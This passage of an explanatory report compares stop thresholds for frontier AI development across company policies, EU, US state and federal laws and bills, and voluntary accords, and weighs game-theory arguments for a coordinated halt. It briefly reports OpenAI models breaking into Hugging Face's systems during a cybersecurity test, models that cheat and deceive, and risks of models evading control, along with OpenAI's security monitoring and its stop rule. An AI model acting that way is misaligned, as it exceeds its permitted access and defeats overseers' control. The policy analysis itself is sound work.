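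METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. If crossing the threshold had meant stopping, billions of dollars of work could have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is far too small for anyone to measure.

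On November 10 Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the whole company and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

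Acting on a forecast is probably wise, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research that caused it is already finished. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts because it thought they could help other developers go faster.

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to the determination by recording and analysing all critical AI development activity, attempting ambitious security projects, testing its models systematically for misalignment, and publishing reports on all this with at least one outside reviewer. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic can carry them all out without stopping a training run. The 2025 policy would have required a halt if a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards.

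### What happens when a rival moves ahead

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its AI research threshold.

One clause applies when Anthropic is in the lead. If it has such a model or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and deployment until it can, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". So if Anthropic were six months ahead and a competitor kept training, its duty to wait would end within those six months, whether or not it had made its model safe.

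Another clause applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. A single careless competitor therefore means the clause doesn't apply. When it does, Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' overall protection against risk, and will delay until it has done so.

Suppose A and B, which finished similar models in the same month, both adopted these clauses. Since neither is clearly in the lead, neither has to wait. They also don't have to match each other's safeguards, because they lack strong evidence about them. The clauses apply when one company is far ahead or when every company at the frontier is demonstrably careful. They don't apply to a close race between companies that know little about each other, which is where a stop threshold would help most.

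OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

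Critics of the exception usually underrate its last condition. If companies A and B both adopted it, A could relax its safeguards to a level slightly above B's, but B could not then relax in response, because two companies cannot each be more careful than the other. In principle, this would stop the exception from turning into a race to abandon safeguards, but it depends on A knowing what safeguards B really has, and A has a strong incentive to underestimate them.

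Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, ordinarily decide whether to go ahead. But if the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those that other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. This makes it harder for Anthropic to relax its standards quietly, though both bodies are part of its own governance.

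Google DeepMind's policy depends less on rivals. The company acknowledges that its security measures have their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms and policies.

The table compares the rules of the three companies for AI that automates AI research.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
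|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | April 2025, under revision | April 2026 |
| Quantity measured | Pace of AI progress, or ability to replace research staff | Time per model generation, or skill compared with human scientists | Capabilities relevant to AI research and misalignment |
| Level | Twice the earlier pace, or full replacement at competitive cost | Five times the 2024 pace for several months, or a superhuman research agent | A level at which the model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards |
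| Who measures | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What halts | Development and deployment, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close rivals are demonstrably careful | Further development, until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | Wide release, until the governance body approves a safety case |
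| If a rival moves ahead | The leader's duty to delay ends | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it stays more protective than the rival | Security measures lose some of their benefit if rivals do not adopt them |

### When companies did halt work

The policies do sometimes affect training. OpenAI stopped a good deal of work in the summer of 2026, and its account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is unusually specific about what stopped.

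In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 7, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller runs, and many other Astra workloads were on hold pending stronger security.

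OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the break-in, rapid progress in its internal research and preliminary evidence that Astra was approaching the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework therefore contributed to the decision, but the finding about Astra alone might not have led to the same slowdown. The break-in had embarrassed OpenAI and shown what models could do, and the company wrote that it now needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

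OpenAI also reported that the pause caused great cost and delays to its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The monitoring system has its own, smaller stop rule. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is clearer than most rules for whole models because it has a trigger, a deadline and a default that favours stopping.

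On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* described the stronger safeguards OpenAI would require for release. So reaching the highest level in the framework led to a delay and better protection, and then OpenAI proceeded. This is how a threshold with a condition for restarting should work, if the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI wrote the condition after its model had approached the threshold, and then decided for itself that the condition had been met.

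Anthropic also slowed down in November 2026, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). The policy leaves Anthropic free to do this, and Amodei described the company's actions as voluntary. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That decision would depend on Anthropic's leaders changing their minds, which B could neither predict nor check.

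### What the companies share

The companies' policies do not use a common number. Two companies have chosen figures for the speed-up of AI research, and one figure is two and a half times the other. The companies could quickly adopt a single figure if antitrust law allows it, but that alone would change little.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds would still measure different things. OpenAI compares the time per generation with 2024, while Anthropic compares the growth of overall capability with its fastest earlier progress and with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. A company that had an unusually slow 2024 would reach OpenAI's threshold sooner than an equally capable company that had a fast one. An evaluator with the kind of access METR had to Anthropic's private data could apply one method to both companies. But METR and Anthropic needed months to discuss a threshold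 at a single company, and Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published.

The policies differ most in what they require once a company reaches a threshold. At their AI research thresholds, OpenAI must halt, Anthropic must mainly investigate and report, and Google DeepMind must get a safety case approved before wide release. None of the three has to stop because another has crossed a threshold. When OpenAI held back its largest run in August, its rivals' policies did not require them to slow down, and a rival could have used the time to catch up.

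Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors comes closest to a shared obligation. If another company adopted the same promise, and each could show the other that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, either company would have to delay its own work if it fell behind the other's standard. This would not require a treaty, but the companies would need to know a great deal about each other. Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply.

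## Does any law or government agreement require developers to stop?

No law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to stop training when its model reaches a set level of capability. Governments have set many thresholds, but crossing one usually requires the developer to send a report, run a test or add a safeguard. In some places officials can block a release. Very few rules can halt training or a company's own use of a model. A and B have to decide about training and internal use because A's new model can speed up A's research even if A never sells it.

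### The European Union

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is the same for every developer. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Otherwise it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Aletihad (2026) contrasts these binding rules with an earlier US order that relied heavily on voluntary commitments and that Trump revoked on returning to office.

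These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's current rate of revenue. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the EU can stop sales in Europe. But a developer that meets these duties may train a model with any amount of compute above 10²⁵ FLOP.

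A company that signs the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If it judges them unacceptable, or expects that it soon will, it must reduce them to an acceptable level before proceeding. It might withhold, restrict or recall the model, or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. Read literally, this commitment requires the company to stop development as well as release until the risks are acceptable.

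But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments, though the code is stricter about their form. A signatory must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, include at least one level the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. A and B could both satisfy this with different levels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, although together they are the most authoritative reading of the Act short of a court ruling.

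A's decision also falls in a gap in the Act. The Act does not apply to research and development before a company puts a model on the market, and its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether AI research is essential to an AI company's products. If it isn't, A could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, use it to help develop the next one, and have very few obligations to the Commission until it put a model on the market.

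### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt. Every three months or so, they send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California would therefore require A only to report on its unreleased research model.

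SB 53 might still force a halt indirectly. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company's framework says it will halt development at some level and the company continues, it has broken the law. But the company writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also leave out any promise it doesn't want to be legally enforceable. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The fine is also small compared with what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure, which is about $1 million every 13 minutes at its rate for July to September 2026.

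New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The ban would have been hard to apply because it set no numerical threshold for risk, but the bill would have been the first American law to bar a frontier developer from releasing a model.

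California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Such oversight could provide the outside measurement that a stop rule needs, but someone would still have to decide what happens after a bad result.

### China

China's binding rules apply mostly when a service is released. Since August 15, 2023, interim measures have required a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment focuses much more on forbidden content, including political content, than on loss of control. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service. The measures do not cover research, or models not offered to the public in China.

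The AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document whose second version appeared in September 2025, does discuss AI systems escaping human control. However, it is guidance for developers and regulators, and it sets no capability level at which a developer must stop. A Chinese company in B's position therefore needs permission to launch a chatbot but not to train its successor.

### Voluntary agreements and one compulsory order

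On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models for 30 days before release, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version had allowed 90 days. In August, a White House meeting between officials and the largest AI companies led to a further voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish it. Smaller developers were unhappy, with good reason, because they could not plan around a framework they had not seen.

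Between those two dates the government acted much more forcefully. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes Anthropic's statement that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers to comply. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. It was based on export control law, a use of that law that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented and legally uncertain.

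The June order is the clearest case of the US government taking a frontier model out of use, but it had few of the features of a stop threshold. No published capability level triggered it, and it applied to only one company. It did not stop Anthropic from training models, and the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The order is still some evidence that governments can act quickly on frontier models, since the Commerce Department acted by letter and the models were soon unavailable.

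The president's main agreement with the industry came on September 29, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the text says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

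- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

Suppose A's controls show that its new model can do half of the company's research. The internal team confirms that the monitoring works, the auditor agrees, and the board committee reads the report. A has now met the accord's terms and may continue training. The accord sets no common limit on risk and gives nobody outside the company the power to stop it. The board committee could halt training, but it could already do that before the accord, and B would learn of the halt only if A chose to disclose it.

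Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". Amodei's description seems fairer. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on a common stop threshold, although the accord does not call for one.

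The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and it gives no one the power to stop a developer. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The shared alerts could still be useful, because a developer cannot respond to an accident at another company if it never hears about it.

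### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill would create a power to halt training. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Most of the bill's thresholds trigger documentation and reporting requirements. A developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Larger developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for an annual audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also hire a licensed evaluator and give the evaluator continuing access to their records. The evaluator judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic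 risk.

A separate part of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The licensed evaluator must refer such a case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without notice if there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.

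To go further, the Secretary needs a written finding and must first give the developer time to seek a hearing, at which the government bears the burden of proof. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer could face a halt of up to 135 days before the government had to justify it again. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

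As written, these provisions are better than those of most stop rules. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. An order normally also covers new versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs. Otherwise, A could obey the order and still use the suspended model's answers to train a replacement.

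The bill's weakness as a stop threshold is its trigger, an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model helping with a weapon, acting as a criminal would without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. "Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending". A Secretary could argue that the risk need only exist now, even if the harm is years away, or could wait until a disaster is about to happen. The bill sets no measured level that would decide between these readings.

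The FRONTIER Act's list of dangers does not include the automation of AI research. If A's model completed 33 of the 60 tasks in the invented rule, A would have crossed that rule's threshold, but the Act would not require any action. To act, the Secretary would have to show that the model might, for example, escape A's control and cause mass harm.

Even a successful order might bind only A. The order has to name the developer and the model. It also covers the developer's affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with the developer, but not a competitor. The Secretary could issue a second order to B, but would need to show that B's model was dangerous too. If B's model completed only 24 tasks, B could keep training while A waited.

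The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ by regulation but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers could one day train a dangerous model using less compute than the threshold, and officials could not act on it under this power until Congress amended the law.

The bill would also leave the decision to a single politician, the Secretary. The Secretary would have to consider an evaluator's referral but could decline to issue an order for the sake of, say, a trade truce with China.

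### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but mainly at deployment. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at companies above a certain size, and lists automated research among four kinds of catastrophic risk. It says the government should be able to "block or deter" deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with safeguards against misuse of that power.

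In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's narrow power to block a model's release or use. The power would cover only foreseeable and imminent risks of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

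Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than it is today.

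The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. A laboratory could choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This would seriously weaken a stop rule, because its trigger depends on evaluators willing to report bad news.

Some critics underrate the case for a court. In June officials withdrew two of Anthropic's models by letter, under a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. A government that can do this can also punish a company it dislikes, and a judge would make that harder. The FRONTIER Act also provides for a hearing and judicial review, but only after the halt, while Anthropic's draft would keep the model in use during the argument. That difference matters a great deal if the danger is imminent.

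Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The company's reported response did not include a promise to let officials halt training.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

By contrast, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, would pause advanced AI development immediately and make the government responsible for saying when it could resume. The pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. A person who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could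 face dissolution, which the bill's summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. The summary's definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. If the ban is meant to forbid systems far beyond human ability, this threshold is much too low, and some existing models arguably meet it already. The agency would supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, so whether companies have to delete products they now sell could depend on this wording.

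*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises to stop. A and B would both halt on the day the law took effect, so nobody would need to measure whose model was further ahead. But the pause would be triggered by a date instead of a finding of danger, and it would end only as quickly as officials could build an agency. An administration could shorten the pause by rushing out weak rules, or take years if it disliked AI. The bill covers foreign developers only by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

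Fortune reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on milder rules. In March, Sanders had already proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (US Senate, 2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres. An older Senate bill by Josh Hawley would require testing by the Department of Energy and fine developers that refused at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

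### Calls for a common framework

Some officials have begun to ask for something closer to a shared rule. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot oblige any country to join such a framework. Governments could build on existing treaty proposals, which are already fairly detailed.

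State officials in the United States have also called for a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development. States could give such a framework some legal force through their own laws, but the federal bills would limit what those laws could do. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

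The table shows how far each instrument's power to stop work extends.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Can it halt training? | Can it halt internal use? | Can it block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | No | Mostly outside its scope | Yes, in the EU |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes, if the signatory judges the risk unacceptable | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
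| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Only if the framework requires it; regular risk summaries | Only if the framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 | No general power | No general power | No general power; amendments removed a ban |
| China's interim measures | In force since August 2023 | No | No | Yes, for public services |
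| China's safety governance framework | Guidance | No | No | No |
| US export control order on Anthropic | Issued June 12, 2026 | No | For foreign employees | It led Anthropic to disable two models |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary | Yes, by the same order | Yes, by the same order |
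| Anthropic's draft | Unpublished bill, leaked; revision promised | No | A court could block a model's "use" | Yes, by court order |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Bill | Yes, for all advanced AI until rules exist | Not clearly, apart from the ban on superintelligence | Yes, until the new agency approves |

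## Why agree on a common stopping point, and why not?

No law requires A and B to stop together, and each company's policy lets it continue while the other continues. Whether they should want a rule that binds both depends on what each would do without one.

### The collective action argument

The case for agreement rests on four premises:

1. If A's next model causes a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on people outside A, while A keeps the profits if nothing goes wrong.
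2. If A halts alone, B carries on and takes A's lead.
3. B faces the same choice.
4. Both companies would prefer a joint halt to a race in which both take the risk.

If all this is true, each company will continue development no matter what it expects the other to do, and both will end up worse off than if both had stopped. So each has a reason to accept a rule that binds them both.

Suppose, using invented figures, that companies A and B are each worth $100 billion if both halt or both continue. If only one halts, its value falls to $50 billion and the other's rises to $150 billion. Each company that continues adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would make both worthless. The table gives their expected values in billions of dollars.

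| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A 100, B 100 | A 45, B 135 |
| A continues | A 135, B 45 | A 80, B 80 |

A gains 35 by continuing, whether B halts or continues. So both continue, and each ends up with 80 instead of the 100 it would get if both halted. The table omits the harm to everyone else, as A would in its own calculations, so A would make the same choice whether the catastrophe killed a thousand people or a billion.

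Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, says the term doesn't fit, because the danger is now so great that stopping makes sense even for a single laboratory, and one laboratory's stop would make it easier for others to follow. Whether stopping alone makes sense depends on the size of the risk. With the invented figures, A would do better to halt whatever B did if each company added more than a third to the chance of catastrophe, instead of a tenth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

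*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a global disaster harms A equally whoever causes it, so the harm counts on both sides of A's decision and cancels out. Making the disaster worse therefore does not deter A. Halting makes A safer only if it lowers the total risk. In the table, A's halt lowers that risk by 10 points, but if B would soon run the whole risk anyway, A gains no safety by waiting.

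The timing of a stop may matter as much as the size of the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if their models are not too far beyond what safety research can handle, and both race if the gap is larger. A plausible reason is that firms lose little by waiting a short time for safety research and a great deal by waiting a long time. Under some further conditions, including one on how firms discount future profits, they race forever. So if two firms agree to stop early, they may be committing to little more than they would choose anyway, while a late stopping point would take effect just when both most want to break the agreement.

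### Before anyone knows whom it will hurt

Two companies should also find it easier to agree on a threshold before either is near it. Neither yet knows which will be ahead, so both have reason to choose a level they could accept whether leading or trailing. Once company A's model is clearly ahead, company B will argue for a higher threshold or for one that stops only A.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some agreements are possible only behind a "veil of ignorance", while nobody knows who will gain power from advanced AI. It also notes that if states commit to act when a test gives a certain result, then until that happens they have to do little beyond designing and running the test. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that states would prefer coordinated restraint to a race with uncertain winners, even if the eventual winner would have regretted the restraint.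 This holds only if each state judges the risks large enough, and the paper does not estimate those risks.

Companies already know roughly who is ahead, and a leader that expects to stay ahead has less reason to accept limits. This is an argument for agreeing soon, before the lead becomes clearer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which presents a draft treaty for a halt, adds two more: nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and the longer governments wait, the more widely AI chips spread and the harder they are to track.

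### From a company's proposal to an industry's slogan

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would do little except change who was in front. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control.

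In late July, employees of the leading companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) explained that such tools would have to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

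People who disagreed about slowing down could all sign the letter because it did not yet ask anyone to do so. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". By one count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, though the signatories included many senior people. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

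Amodei went further on September 12, with an essay calling on companies to slow down. Two things had persuaded him: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law now stands in the way.
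- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Berkowitz records that within nine hours of the essay's publication, Musk wrote "Dario is right," Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman also promised to allow embedded evaluators. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American companies' warnings "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down.

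These endorsements mattered because Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown and the four laboratories rarely agree. But Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed only a direction, and none of them named a level at which their company would stop.

### A halt or a slower pace

Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They want to prevent an explosion in the speed of research.

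Others want work to stop now. In August, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, demanding that they keep their companies' written promises to pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the July letter asked for time to "strengthen oversight" instead of the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares on the substance but thought that many people would not have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop".

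In his November essay, Amodei rejected a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He wants legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to join a verified pause, which is hard to reconcile with his rejection unless he meant only an open-ended pause or one that nobody could verify.

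Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, speaks for the AI Futures Project and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to show China it is serious and to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, whereas Amodei hopes for large gains from an extra year or two. The project's model also suggests that mild pacing can have little effect. It estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

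A stop threshold lies between these positions. It lets companies continue work for now, as Amodei wants, but commits them to halting later, though Lifland would prefer that they halt now.

### Would the extra time do any good?

Amodei objected to the 2023 pause on the grounds that nobody could have used the time well, but he thinks this objection no longer applies. He compares studying the dangers of that era's models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do cheat, deceive and attack computer systems, so researchers can now observe these faults and test remedies.

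*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out when a delay is worth having. A month's halt adds a month of exposure to the dangers already present, so it helps only if that month's safety research reduces later risk by more. Suppose that existing models carry a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each month, and that development after the halt carries a total risk of 20 percent. If a month of research removes one-fiftieth of the later risk, it lowers that risk by 0.4 percentage points, well above the 0.1 points the halt adds, and the halt is well worth it. If the research removes only one five-hundredth, it lowers the later risk by 0.04 points and the halt does net harm.

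Researchers would have plenty to do during a stop. Drake Thomas of Anthropic would use the time for better ways to see inside models, more practice for outside auditors, and defences against engineered diseases, among other things. But companies might not assign enough people to this work. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote in August that, as far as Shavit knew, only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers worked on aligning and controlling self-improving AI. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Shavit's plea to move many more researchers to that work. If A halts its training runs but its researchers keep looking for better algorithms, the 2023 objection will still hold.

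### Delayed benefits

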